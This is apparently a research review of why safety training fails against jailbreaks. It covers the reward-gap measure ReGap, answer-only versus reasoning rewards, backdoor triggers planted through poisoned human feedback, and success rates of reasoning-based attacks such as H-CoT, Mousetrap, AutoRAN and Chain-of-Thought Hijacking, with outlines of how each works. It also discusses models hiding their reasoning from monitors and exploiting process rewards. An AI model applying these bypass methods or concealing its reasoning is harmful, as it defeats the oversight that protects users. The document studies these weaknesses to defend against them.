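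$$\pi^*(z\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z\mid x)\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x,z)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\propto$ means equal up to a factor that all paths share. If two paths always end in the same refusal, the sum is the same for both. Training then leaves their relative frequency exactly as it was in the reference model.

The loss in direct preference optimization depends on ReGap, which here compares the probabilities of two answers, each summed over the reasoning chains that lead to it. If the mix of chains changes but those sums don't, ReGap and the loss stay the same. ReGap calculated on answers alone therefore cannot reveal unsafe reasoning behind a refusal, although a researcher could calculate it on the chain and answer together.

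These formulas are idealised, because nobody can add up the probabilities of every possible chain of thought. Developers who train on written examples can include a chain in each one, as OpenAI did for GPT-5, so that the model imitates the reasoning as well as the answer. Preference pairs can include chains too. The argument therefore fits reinforcement learning with an answer-only reward much better than training on written examples or preference pairs.

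### Two paths to one refusal

The chatbot that must never name the murderer in a detective novel could take two paths when asked about the culprit. On the first, it recognises that the question asks for the forbidden name and refuses. On the second, it works through the alibis, finds the murderer, and then declines to give the name. The user receives the same refusal on both paths, so an answer-only reward is 1 for each.

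Now a reader asks a kind of question that was missing from the training. Suppose the chatbot still refuses whenever it takes the first path. On the second path it finds the murderer as before, but it learned to withhold the name on other kinds of question, and here it does so only 10% of the time. Two versions of the chatbot differ only in how often they take each path:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
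|---|---|---|
| Recognises the forbidden request | 40% | 95% |
| Solves the case, then withholds the name | 60% | 5% |
| Refusals on training questions | 100% | 100% |
| Refusals on the new kind of question | 46% | 95.5% |

No score based on answers to the training questions could separate the two versions, but a measure that compares the reasoning with the answer could. *SafeRBench* (2025), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, includes such a measure, trajectory coherence, which is low when risky reasoning precedes a safe answer.

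The example favours Lin and colleagues because it assumes that recognition is perfectly reliable. A disguised request can also defeat recognition, and sometimes a model has to do part of the task before it can recognise the harm. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe a model that refused an obscured request only after working out that the request concerned a weapon part. Its chain of thought began much like that of a model that went on to comply.

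### How far a score on the answer reaches

An answer-only reward has no effect on the second path only if that path never ends badly in training. Suppose that, under the reference model, the chatbot gives away the name in a fraction $q$ of its answers on the second path. With a reward of 1 for refusing and 0 for naming the murderer, the exact solution multiplies the odds of the second path against the first by

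$$1-q+q\,e^{-1/\beta}$$

For small $\beta$ this is close to $1-q$, so the penalty is roughly proportional to how often the path ends badly. With $\beta=0.1$ and a starting share of 60%, the path's share falls only to 59.5% if it reveals the name 2% of the time. The share falls to 43% if the path reveals the name half the time, and to nearly zero if it always does.

In the 2% case, the same solution also lowers the chance of naming the murderer after solving the case to about one in a million. Training has made the answers safe while leaving most of the risky reasoning in place, which is the situation Lin and colleagues worry about. But that reasoning causes no harmful answers on the questions that training covered.

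Research on mathematical reasoning also suggests that outcomes carry information about the steps before them. *AutoPSV* (2024) proves that a well-trained model that learns only from final results will score a partial solution by its probability of ending in a correct answer. An overview, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), describes an earlier comparison between scoring final answers and giving feedback on individual steps. Scoring final answers was enough to make wrong answers rare but did not guarantee correct reasoning, though reward models trained on outcomes did learn to approximate the feedback on steps.

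Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the most general result. They consider a learner that sees only the total reward of each sequence of steps and has to estimate the reward of every step. The error in its estimate of any policy's total reward is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of sequences in the data, and $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and steps, between how often the policy takes a step and how often the data contains it. If the policy takes some step 100 times as often as the data does, the learner may need 100 times as much data for the same accuracy. If the data never contains the step, $C$ is infinite and the guarantee disappears.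 With good coverage, learning from totals needs at most moderately more data than learning from step-by-step scores.

This does not refute Lin and colleagues, because the total in the theorem adds up the rewards for all the steps, and an unsafe step would lower it. An answer-only reward gives the reasoning no value of its own. Under that reward, solving the case and withholding the name is as good as recognising the request, so a learner that recovered the reward perfectly would rate the two equally. The theorem does make the idea of coverage more precise. For a language model, a situation consists of the prompt and everything written so far, so training can include a prompt and still miss the chains of thought that an attack produces from it.

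### A separate cause or a lack of coverage

An answer-only reward therefore produces harmful answers only where the training prompts already leave a gap, so it is not a third cause of jailbreaks alongside noisy labels and missing prompts. As with the video-game agent that ignored the coin, two habits earn the same reward in training, and the model may learn the wrong one. Scoring only the answer can make a gap more damaging, because more habits earn full reward, including some that fail outside the training data.

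If coverage is the main problem, developers should be able to make progress without scoring the reasoning. Peng and colleagues tested this. They first showed that a model's answer depends strongly on the reasoning before it. One model gave safe answers to 72% of harmful requests, but to only 35% when its chain of thought began with 200 words from a less safe model. They then trained models with rewards that depended only on the prompt and the final response, but started half of the safety prompts from flawed reasoning. To earn a high reward, the model had to abandon that reasoning. They tested an 8-billion-parameter model on WildJailbreak, a set of adversarial prompts, without inserting any reasoning. It gave safe answers 24% of the time before training, 73% after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same training prompts, and 89% after the new method. Starting training from safe reasoning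 worked worse than inserting none, presumably because the model could earn the reward by following it.

Zhang and colleagues restarted training from unsafe reasoning that the model itself had produced. This raised the share of safe answers from Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on WildJailbreak to 95%, compared with 83% for ordinary reinforcement learning and 80% for Peng and colleagues' method. Borrowed mistakes may therefore be less useful than the model's own. Both teams needed a separate classifier to find unsafe reasoning, and they used its judgements to choose where training started but not to calculate the reward.

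An experiment by Lin and colleagues complicates the coverage explanation. They trained a model on 3,000 of their own attack prompts, first on example replies and then on preferences, but their attack's success rate fell only from 85.1% to 60.8%. However, the attack adapts to the model's replies, so 3,000 prompts may cover little of what it can generate. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the answer-only objective, because they did not train a comparison model on the same prompts with its reasoning scored.

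The second result shows that training on the reasoning also has limits. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests STAR-1, a model trained to imitate carefully chosen safe chains of thought. The model refused every direct harmful request, but 45% of its responses were unsafe on an unfamiliar kind of request, where it had to infer the harmful aim from scattered fragments.

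### The dispute over scoring the reasoning

Lin and colleagues conclude that alignment methods should regulate the reasoning process. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RAPO*, do this with two rewards. A judge model rates how complex the prompt is and scores the safety reasoning at the start of the chain. It gives 1 for analysis suited to the prompt, 0 for too little or too much, and −1 for none. The other reward is 1 or −1, depending on the final response. Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from examples to begin with a paragraph of safety reasoning. For a small Qwen model, they measured these attack success rates on WildJailbreak, with a judge that read both the reasoning and the response:

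| Training | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 70.9% |
| Examples only | 36.1% |
| Reasoning reward only | 34.4% |
| Answer reward only | 22.3% |
| Both rewards | 15.8% |

Adding the reasoning reward to the answer reward lowered the attack success rate by 6.5 points, which supports the remedy. The reasoning reward alone lowered it little more than the examples had. This second result is hard to reconcile with the view that unscored reasoning is the main weakness, though it comes from one small model.

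Scoring only the reasoning also misses cases where the answer departs from it. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists inconsistency between reasoning and answer among the risky patterns in these models. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) addresses it with a rubric that awards up to 0.4 out of 1.0 points for an answer whose logic follows entirely from the chain of thought. Developers would also need judges suited to the task. According to *Beyond Content Safety* (2026), existing process reward models are built to detect errors in reasoning, not unsafe or manipulated chains.

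The main objection is that such a reward may teach models to hide their reasoning. The judge scores the text of the chain rather than the computation that produced the answer, which is what the developer cares about. The chatbot could raise its score by learning to recognise forbidden requests, or by writing about safety instead of the alibis while still solving the case. Both would earn the same reward, so the original problem returns in a form that is harder to detect. *ENIGMA* (2025) notes that chains of thought help with safety only if they are faithful to the model's computations, and cites findings that reasoning models may rationalise or hide those computations. A textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), warns that models can exploit process rewards with steps that look mathematically serious but do none of the necessary work.

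The risk of penalizing harmful reasoning in the chain of thought depends on whether the model can do the harmful task without writing that reasoning down. If it can't, the penalty also removes its ability to do the task, but otherwise the model can still do it and anyone monitoring its chain of thought loses a warning. DeepSeek's safety reward for R1 covered the chain of thought, while OpenAI's for GPT-5 did not.

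*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes rewarding chains for being informative instead of for looking safe. The quantity to maximise is the conditional mutual information between chain and output,

$$I(Y;Z\mid X)=H(Y\mid X)-H(Y\mid X,Z)$$

where $H$ is uncertainty. It measures how much better an observer can predict the output after reading the chain than from the prompt alone. This gives a model less reason to conceal a plan that it is about to carry out. It does little about the chatbot's second path, however. On a training question that the chatbot always refuses, an observer already knows that a refusal is coming, so neither path can do much to make it more predictable.

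*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) avoids the dispute by training the model to represent risk internally before the chain begins. The method made various attacks less successful without harming reasoning ability. It should help least when the harm becomes apparent only during the reasoning. When Peng and colleagues inserted flawed reasoning, 69% of the first self-corrections came after the first quarter of the chain that the model then wrote.

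## Controlled tests of the reward gap

Xie and colleagues tested their reward misspecification account in four ways, using chat models from 2023 and 2024 that write no separate chain of thought. Three tests compare ReGap across prompts, and one swaps the reference model. None of the tests changes the trained models or their rewards, so the results can show whether a low ReGap accompanies harmful replies, but not whether correcting the reward would prevent them.

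### Models trained on reversed preferences

One test used models trained on a deliberately wrong reward. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) showed how a malicious labeller could create such a model. The labeller adds a secret trigger (a short string of characters) to some prompts and marks the more harmful of two replies as the better one. A reward model trained on these labels still ranks replies normally on ordinary prompts, but tends to reverse the ranking when the trigger is present. Reinforcement learning can then pass the reversal on to the language model. Rando, Croce and colleagues trained five versions of Llama 2 7B this way, each with its own trigger in 25% of the preference data (*Competition Report*, 2024).

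Xie and colleagues measured how often ReGap was negative for these five models, using the raw pretrained Llama 2 7B as the reference. It was negative about 20% of the time on plain prompts, about 40% with the other four models' triggers, and nearly 99% with the model's own trigger.

The choice of replies explains part of this pattern. For each prompt, Xie and colleagues sampled the safe reply from the poisoned model without a trigger and the harmful reply from the same model with its true trigger. A model's own reply to a prompt tends to have a high implicit reward at that prompt, because the average implicit reward over the model's replies is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model, which is never negative.

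When the true trigger is present, only the harmful reply has this advantage, so ReGap would tend to fall below zero for any trigger whose effect came from fine-tuning. The 99% figure confirms that training produced the harmful replies, but this was already known because Rando and colleagues had planted the triggers.

The 20% of plain prompts with a negative ReGap are harder to explain, because the safe reply was the model's own answer and so had the advantage. Suppose fine-tuning raises the safe reply's log-probability from −12 to −5 and the harmful reply's from −60 to −50. ReGap is then 7 − 10 = −3, yet the trained model's log-odds still favour the safe reply by 45. Both replies may have become more likely because fine-tuning taught the model to write like a chatbot. Some of the replies drawn without a trigger may also have been harmful, which would make the comparison meaningless for those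 prompts.

Rando and colleagues measured the same models without using ReGap. They trained a separate reward model on the preference data without the reversed labels and used it to score the models' replies, with higher scores for safer ones. Averaged over the five models, the score was 2.5 with no trigger, 0.8 with random strings and −7.3 with the true triggers. Unfamiliar characters of any kind thus seem to have made the replies somewhat less safe, which fits the rise in negative gaps from 20% to 40%. The results agree less closely for individual models. Random strings lowered the score most for the first model, while Xie and colleagues found the third especially sensitive to other models' triggers, with a negative gap more than half the time. The two studies used different strings, so this mismatch may mean little.

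The planted triggers also represent only one of the two causes that Xie and colleagues propose, since the quarter of the preference data that contained the trigger had the wrong labels. The test has no equivalent of the other cause, missing prompts, as when a reasoning task is unlike anything in the safety data.

Rando and Tramèr's own experiments come closer to a causal test, because they varied the share of reversed labels and trained new models each time. They gave these results for models with 7 billion parameters:

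| Reversed labels | Reward model ranks the safer reply higher, with trigger | Trigger makes the language model harmful |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | No |
| 1% | 42% | No |
| 3% | 38% | No |
| 4% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 28% | Yes |
| 10% | 27% | Yes |

Reversing enough labels made the language model harmful, so errors in a reward can cause this kind of failure. Reinforcement learning also mattered, since the trigger did not work on new prompts and topics when Rando and Tramèr trained models on the poisoned examples by imitation alone.

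But a model could still behave safely after training on a wrong reward. With 4% of labels reversed, the reward model preferred the more harmful reply on about 70% of triggered prompts, yet the language model trained on that reward remained safe. This is the opposite of generalising badly from a sound reward, which theory allows. The outcome depended partly on the length of training. With 3% of labels reversed, a second pass of reinforcement learning was enough to make the trigger work. Measuring ReGap at 4% would be especially informative, because it would show whether the measure follows the reward used in training or only the model's behaviour. Rando and Tramèr released their poisoned models, so other researchers could calculate it.

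### Telling successful attacks from failed ones

A useful measure of vulnerability should also separate attacks that succeed from attacks that fail. Xie and colleagues tested whether the reward gap does this on Vicuna-13B, a chat model fine-tuned from Llama 2. Two automated attack systems supplied altered versions of AdvBench requests, and a keyword judge classified each attack as a success or failure. They compared the reward gap with target loss, the negative log-probability of one fixed harmful reply. Many earlier attack methods tried to minimize this loss.

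Xie and colleagues compared the two measures by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, for every possible cut-off, what share of the successes a measure catches and what share of the failures it wrongly flags. The area under it equals the probability that the measure ranks a random success as more dangerous than a random failure. For ReGap, where lower means more dangerous, this is

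$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P\big(\mathrm{ReGap}_{\text{success}}<\mathrm{ReGap}_{\text{failure}}\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(\mathrm{ReGap}_{\text{success}}=\mathrm{ReGap}_{\text{failure}}\big)$$

Suppose three successful attacks have gaps of −4, −1 and 3, and four failed ones have gaps of 2, 6, 9 and 15. The successful attack has the smaller gap in eleven of the twelve possible success-failure pairs (all but 3 and 2), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the gaps, so adding ten to every gap would leave it unchanged, even though none would then be negative.

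ReGap scored 0.97 and target loss 0.82. Prompts with a negative ReGap almost always succeeded, but many with a very low target loss failed.

The source of the prompts may have inflated the difference, but not by enough to explain it. One attack system had optimised its prompts on a version of ReGap, and the other on target loss. On first attempts against Vicuna-13B, the ReGap system succeeded on 48.1% of requests and the other on 19.5%, so ReGap could have separated successes from failures partly by telling the two systems' prompts apart. But ReGap's AUROC would have been only about 0.66 if it had ranked every prompt from the more successful system as more dangerous than every prompt from the other and had done no better than chance within each system. Target loss may have been at the greater disadvantage, because both systems favoured prompts that made the fixed harmful reply likely, which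 left less variation in target loss for predicting success.

The choice of target loss as the baseline matters more. Target loss doesn't measure how likely the model is to refuse, and refusal is what a keyword judge detects. ReGap accounts for that likelihood, but so do the trained model's log-odds, which don't require a reference model. ReGap's advantage over target loss therefore doesn't show whether it predicts success better than those log-odds.

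A later experiment casts some doubt on the value of comparing a model with a second one. In *Blink of an eye*, Li, Karan and Chen (2025) tried to detect jailbreaks of Llama 3.1 8B from the ratio between a text's probability under an "unaligned" model and its probability under the safety-trained one. If the unaligned model is the reference, the logarithm of this ratio is the implicit reward with its sign reversed. They tested seven types of jailbreak, all judged successful by StrongREJECT's classifier, and set the cut-off to wrongly flag 1% of harmless conversations.

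At that cut-off, the ratio caught at most 10% of any type of jailbreak. A detector trained on the model's internal activations caught between 66% and 100%, depending on the type. Li and colleagues also tried dropping the unaligned model and using only the reply's probability under the safety-trained one. This caught more jailbreaks than the ratio did in six of the seven types, and up to 57% of a single type.

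Measuring detection at 1% false alarms is a far stricter test than AUROC, which averages over all cut-offs. If the scores of successes and failures followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.97 would mean catching about 63% of successes at 1% false alarms, and 0.82 would mean about 15%. Even on that scale, 10% is poor. But the two experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues scored one text at a time, so nothing cancelled the shifts in reward that a new prompt causes. They also separated jailbreaks from harmless conversations, rather than successful attacks from failed ones. Their unaligned model was a copy of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned further to stop it refusing, rather than the model before safety training. Li and colleagues suggest that this substitute may explain the poor results. Their experiment is evidence against using a single implicit reward as a detector, but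 it is much weaker evidence about ReGap.

### The gap before and after an attack

Xie and colleagues also calculated ReGap for the original AdvBench requests and again after their attack had altered them. Before the attack, the gaps clustered above zero on every model. Afterwards they fell, but by different amounts. The attack success rates are for the 104 requests in the test set:

| Model | ReGap after the attack | Success on first attempt | Success within ten attempts |
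|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | Around zero, nearly half negative | 48.1% | 94.2% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Around zero, nearly half negative | 88.5% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Positive in every case | 4.8% | 10.6% |

The model with the highest gaps was the hardest to attack, which broadly supports the account. The success rates for individual models fit less well with a cut-off at zero. On Mistral, nearly nine in ten first attempts succeeded, but fewer than half of the gaps were negative. If the prompts for which Xie and colleagues report gaps resemble first attempts, at least 38% of first attempts on Mistral succeeded without a negative gap.

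Llama 2 is the clearest exception. Attacks succeeded on 11 of the 104 requests, and ReGap was positive every time. Taken at face value, these attacks are examples of Case 3, in which a jailbreak succeeds without a negative gap.

Some of the 11 successes may not be real, since keyword judges tend to overstate success. The true number is probably not zero, though, because Xie and colleagues also used Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, and it too labelled some of the attacks on Llama 2 as successful.

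A better objection is that Xie and colleagues calculated ReGap with one fixed harmful reply for each request, taken from the benchmark, while a model under attack can give any harmful reply. The invented probabilities below show how this could hide a misspecified reward.

| Reply | Reference model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| The usual refusal | 20% | 30% |
| The fixed harmful reply | 1% | 0.1% |
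| All other harmful replies | 1% | 60% |

For the refusal and the fixed harmful reply, ReGap is $\log(30/20)-\log(0.1/1)$, or +2.7. If we count all the harmful replies together, it is $\log(30/20)-\log(60.1/2)$, or −3.0. The first value is positive because training made one wording rarer, even though it made harmful replies far more likely overall.

Implicit rewards seem to depend heavily on wording. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues analyse how these rewards change during training and show that raising the implicit reward of one reply can leave the reward of another reply with the same meaning unchanged, or even lower it. They then tested six small language models on preference data with replies they had paraphrased or translated into another language. Separate reward models usually ranked these replies more accurately than implicit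 rewards did. When the subject changed to mathematics or programming instead, implicit rewards did about as well or better. Implicit rewards are therefore weak mainly when the wording is unfamiliar, which is the problem with relying on one fixed reply.

The Llama 2 result makes it likely, but not certain, that a jailbreak can succeed without a negative gap. Using the harmful reply that the model actually gave would not remove the uncertainty, because it would reintroduce the bias in the test with planted triggers. A reply drawn from the trained model tends to have a high implicit reward just because the model generated it. A fairer method would average the implicit reward over many harmful replies to each request, written by people or other models, and do the same for refusals.

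### What the reference model contributes

ReGap is supposed to measure what training changed, so the choice of reference model should matter a great deal. Xie and colleagues tested this by changing the reference model in their attack on Llama 2 7B Chat. With the pretrained Llama 2 7B as the reference, the attack succeeded on 10.6% of requests within ten attempts. The rate was the same with TinyLlama, an unrelated pretrained model about a seventh of the size. With no reference model, the attack used only the trained model's log-odds and succeeded on none of the requests.

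On first attempts, the results were 4.8% with the pretrained Llama 2 and zero with TinyLlama. This difference of five requests comes from a single training run of the attack and could easily be due to chance. The drop from 11 requests to none when Xie and colleagues removed the reference model is much less likely to be due to chance.

This result suggests that the reference model adds something to the log-odds, which the comparison with target loss did not show. What it adds may have little to do with reward, though. The log-probability of a harmful reply cannot rise above zero, whereas that of a refusal can fall without limit. Prompts with extreme log-odds may therefore make a particular refusal very unlikely without making the model more willing to help. The model might refuse in different words or write nonsense. A reference model corrects for this because a prompt that makes the refusal's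 wording unlikely for any language model lowers its probability under both models. Xie and colleagues give a similar explanation and describe the reference model's role as regularization. Any competent language model could fill that role, which would explain why TinyLlama worked.

The quantity that results is not the reward account's ReGap. Let $\rho$ be a substitute reference model and $\mathrm{ReGap}_\rho$ the gap calculated with it. Then

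$$\mathrm{ReGap}_{\rho}=\mathrm{ReGap}+\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}-\log\frac{\rho(y^+\mid x)}{\rho(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

The term in square brackets is the difference between the two reference models' estimates of how natural each reply is. If this difference were the same for every prompt, it would shift all the gaps equally. Their order and the AUROC would stay the same, but zero would no longer mark the point where training favoured neither reply. If the difference varies between prompts, the order can also change.

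$\mathrm{ReGap}_\rho$ may help to find dangerous prompts, but it does not measure what Meta rewarded. It combines the effects of safety training with every other difference between TinyLlama and Llama 2 7B Chat, including their size and the text they learned from. By Mitchell and colleagues' argument, it still corresponds to some reward, the one that would turn TinyLlama into Llama 2 7B Chat, but nobody carried out that training.

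The same problem affects the earlier tests. Xie and colleagues used Llama 2 7B as the reference for Vicuna-13B, which was developed from a larger Llama 2 model, and for Mistral, which a different company pretrained. The negative gaps on those two models therefore don't show that their training favoured harmful replies. Of the three models in the table of gaps, only Llama 2 7B Chat was compared with its own pretrained version, and its gaps never fell below zero. The AUROC of 0.97 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on where zero lies, but it also comes from comparing Vicuna-13B with a model it wasn't developed from.

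The attack's objective differed even more from ReGap because it weighted the trained model's log-odds much more heavily than the reference model's. The attack's success is good evidence that the balance between refusing and complying matters more than the probability of one harmful reply, but weaker evidence that errors in the training reward upset that balance.

### Closed models and reasoning models

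Xie and colleagues also took prompts they had generated against Vicuna-7B and tried them on two OpenAI models. The prompts succeeded on the first attempt for 85.6% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 22.1% with GPT-4. These results do not directly measure the gap, because OpenAI does not publish the probabilities needed to calculate ReGap. Of the two proposed causes, missing prompts fit the successful transfer better than noisy labels, because different companies might well overlook the same kinds of prompt, while random labelling mistakes should differ between their datasets. However, the models are not fully independent, since Vicuna learned from people's conversations with ChatGPT.

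Xie and colleagues last revised their paper in April 2025. No other group appears to have published a test of ReGap, and there appears to be no published test on a reasoning model. A test on a reasoning model should use the model from just before its safety training as the reference, instead of the raw pretrained model. A reasoning model has also learned a style of working through problems, and over a long chain of thought the effect of that training could easily outweigh the effect of safety training. For DeepSeek-R1, the reference would be the version from just before the last 400 steps of reinforcement learning, when the explicit safety rewards began.

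The researcher would also have to estimate the probability of an answer by sampling chains of thought. If the harmful answer depends on a chain that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 100 chains has a 90% chance of missing it. Scoring one chain together with its answer avoids this problem but makes the gap depend on the wording of thousands of tokens of reasoning, most of which have nothing to do with safety.

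Researchers have begun to alter the rewards of models that write chains of thought, though for other purposes. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) pairs a true reward with a deliberately wrong one on several tasks. In programming, for example, the true reward is 1 only for code that passes every test, and the wrong one is 1 only for code that passes some tests and fails others. The paper measures whether the model exploits the wrong reward and how well a monitor can detect this from the chain of thought. It does not measure jailbreaks, but its design would suit a study of them because the experimenter knows exactly where the reward is wrong, without having to infer this from the trained model's probabilities.

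## Attack studies: what reasoning-based jailbreaks achieve

Nobody appears to have measured ReGap on a reasoning model, so most of the evidence about jailbreaks that exploit reasoning consists of attack success rates. A high rate shows that an attacker can exploit a weakness with a certain amount of effort. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because a wrong reward and a correct but weak one can lead to the same rate.

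### Requests that the model has to rebuild

Lin and colleagues built an attack that leaves the harmful request out of the prompt and leads the model to reconstruct it during its analysis. They tested the attack with requests from AdvBench and HarmBench, using GPT-4o as the judge. They attribute reasoning-based jailbreaks to rewards that depend only on the model's final answer.

| Model | Type | Average success rate | At least one success in three attempts |
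|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Chat | 88.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | Chat | 82.1% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 58.7% | 66.3% |
| o1 | Reasoning | 40.2% | 46.7% |

On three other chat models, the average rate was between 80.7% and 85.1%. The reasoning models therefore resisted better than all five chat models, which counts somewhat against the idea that stronger reasoning makes a model easier to attack in this way. A chain of thought can also help a model detect where it is being led, and o1 uses its reasoning to check whether a request is safe.

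The two DeepSeek models make the fairest comparison, because DeepSeek trained both from the same pretrained model. DeepSeek-R1's safety reward covered its chain of thought, so its lower rate fits Lin and colleagues' view that training should regulate the reasoning. But the models' training also differed in many other ways, any of which could explain the gap.

Judge errors probably don't explain the difference between GPT-4o and o1. On 400 labelled replies, the judge correctly flagged 92.2% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the safe ones. If its error rates were the same on every model, the true success rates would be about 88% on GPT-4o and 39% on o1.

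When Lin and colleagues put the original request back into the prompt, the attack's success rate fell below 10%. Adapting the guidance to the model's replies added somewhat more than ten percentage points. Hiding the request therefore seems to have mattered more than steering the reasoning, so the attack looks more like an ordinary disguised request than Lin and colleagues suggest.

Mousetrap also makes the model recover a hidden request, but through a series of explicit reasoning steps. In *A Mousetrap*, Yao, Tong and colleagues (2025) reported success rates of 96% on OpenAI's o1-mini, 98% on a Gemini reasoning model and 86% on Claude Sonnet, using harmful requests they had collected themselves. On o1-mini, the success rate rose as the request took more steps to recover, then fell once the model made too many mistakes recovering it.

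This pattern fits Wei and colleagues' finding that encoded requests worked better on a more capable model. Yao and colleagues attribute Mousetrap's success to both mismatched generalization and competing objectives. Their experiments varied the attack but not the model's training, so the results can't separate the effects of these two causes.

### Reasoning that the attacker supplies or prolongs

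In *H-CoT*, Kuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) targeted the safety check in a reasoning model's chain of thought by giving the model text that imitates its own reasoning. They wrote 50 requests on topics such as terrorism and human trafficking, presented each as teaching material, and tried each five or ten times in early 2025.

| Model | Success without the attack | Success with H-CoT |
|---|---|---|
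| o1 | 0.8% | 94.6% |
| o1-pro | 1.2% | 97.6% |
| o3-mini | 8.4% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.6% | 100% |

Kuo and colleagues summarise their results as a fall in refusals from 98% to below 2%. The attack's success rate on o1 is slightly lower than that fall suggests, because they also count an attack as failed if the model neither refuses nor gives harmful content, for instance if it offers comfort when asked about self-harm.

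The attack had a very large effect on the OpenAI models but a much smaller one on DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, which answered most of the requests without it. Part of this difference arose because Kuo and colleagues kept requests that o1 refused, which guaranteed that o1, but not the other companies' models, would answer few of them before the attack. The results are strong evidence that the attack overcomes o1's refusals, but they don't reliably show which company's model was safer overall.

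Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) automate a similar attack in *AutoRAN*, using a second model to write the imitated reasoning. They tried 154 requests from three benchmarks on o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attacking model also judged the results, and by its ratings every request succeeded within ten attempts, with nearly all of those on o3 and Gemini succeeding on the first.

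Hiding the chain of thought so that attackers cannot learn from it is a proposed defence that helped only slightly against AutoRAN. On HarmBench requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, it lowered the attack's success rate from 100% to 96% on o4-mini and from 92% to 86% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, a different attack from H-CoT, gives the model a long stretch of harmless reasoning to do before it reaches the harmful request. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested it on 100 HarmBench requests and re-ran the three older attacks on the same models.

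| Model | Chain-of-Thought Hijacking | H-CoT | AutoRAN | Mousetrap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 60% | 69% | 44% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 65% | 47% | 25% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 100% | 66% | 61% | 60% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 94% | 11% | 5% | 22% |

The new attack also succeeded on every request with DeepSeek-R1 and three other reasoning models. On OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, it succeeded on 68% to 76% of 50 requests. Zhao and colleagues argue that the long reasoning weakens the model's internal refusal signal. That claim needs evidence from inside the model, because the success rates would look the same if the harmless reasoning merely made the prompt unlike anything in the safety data.

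Claude 4 Sonnet resisted AutoRAN almost completely and H-CoT nearly as well, yet the new attack succeeded on it as often as on o4-mini. Low success rates for several reasoning-based attacks are therefore weak evidence that a model will resist a new one.

### Why the same attack gets different results

In Zhao and colleagues' re-run, H-CoT had a far lower success rate than the 94.6% to 100% that Kuo and colleagues reported. The two studies used different models, requests and judges, so the drop can't be attributed to any one of these changes. Other experiments have varied these factors one at a time.

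The measured success rate can depend heavily on the judge. Liang and colleagues used several judges to score the replies that AutoRAN obtained from Gemini 2.5 Flash on the same 50 HarmBench requests. The success rate was 100% with the attacking model as judge, 88% with GPT-4o, 84% with the judging methods from the H-CoT and Mousetrap papers, and 62% with Llama Guard. They attribute the spread to the many replies that gave a structured outline when the request asked for a finished text, such as a persuasive article. An outline of a fraud might give a criminal most of what they need or be almost useless, so it is hard to say which judge was right.

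Zhao and colleagues used the judging method from JailbreakBench, which often overcounted successes in Mu's tests, so the true success rates for Chain-of-Thought Hijacking could be well below 94%. But they judged the re-run attacks the same way, so overcounting doesn't obviously explain why the new attack succeeded more often.

Changing only the requests can have an even larger effect. When Liang and colleagues re-ran Mousetrap on o3 with the same judge throughout, it succeeded on 92% of AdvBench requests, 76.3% of StrongREJECT requests and 24% of HarmBench requests. HarmBench is not always the hardest of the three, since Mousetrap succeeded most often on it, at 93.1%, in Yao and colleagues' own tests on Claude Sonnet.

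Papers also score repeated attempts differently. Suppose an attack has a 60% chance of success on every attempt at every request. Averaging over attempts, as Kuo and colleagues did, gives a rate of 60%. Yao and colleagues use one rule that requires at least two successes in three attempts and another that requires three, which would give 65% and 22%. Counting a request as answered if any of three attempts succeeds, as in the last column of Lin and colleagues' results, would give 94%.

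Real attempts are less independent than the formula assumes. If they were independent, Lin and colleagues' 40.2% success rate on o1 would rise to 79% over three attempts, but it reached only 46.7%, because the attack mostly failed on the same requests each time. Repeating an attack may therefore gain less than the formula predicts, unless the attack adapts after each failure, as AutoRAN does.

A model's name doesn't fully identify what a study tested. Kuo and colleagues found that o1 became noticeably less safe between January and February 2025. They tested it through ChatGPT's website, where OpenAI can change the model or its instructions without notice.

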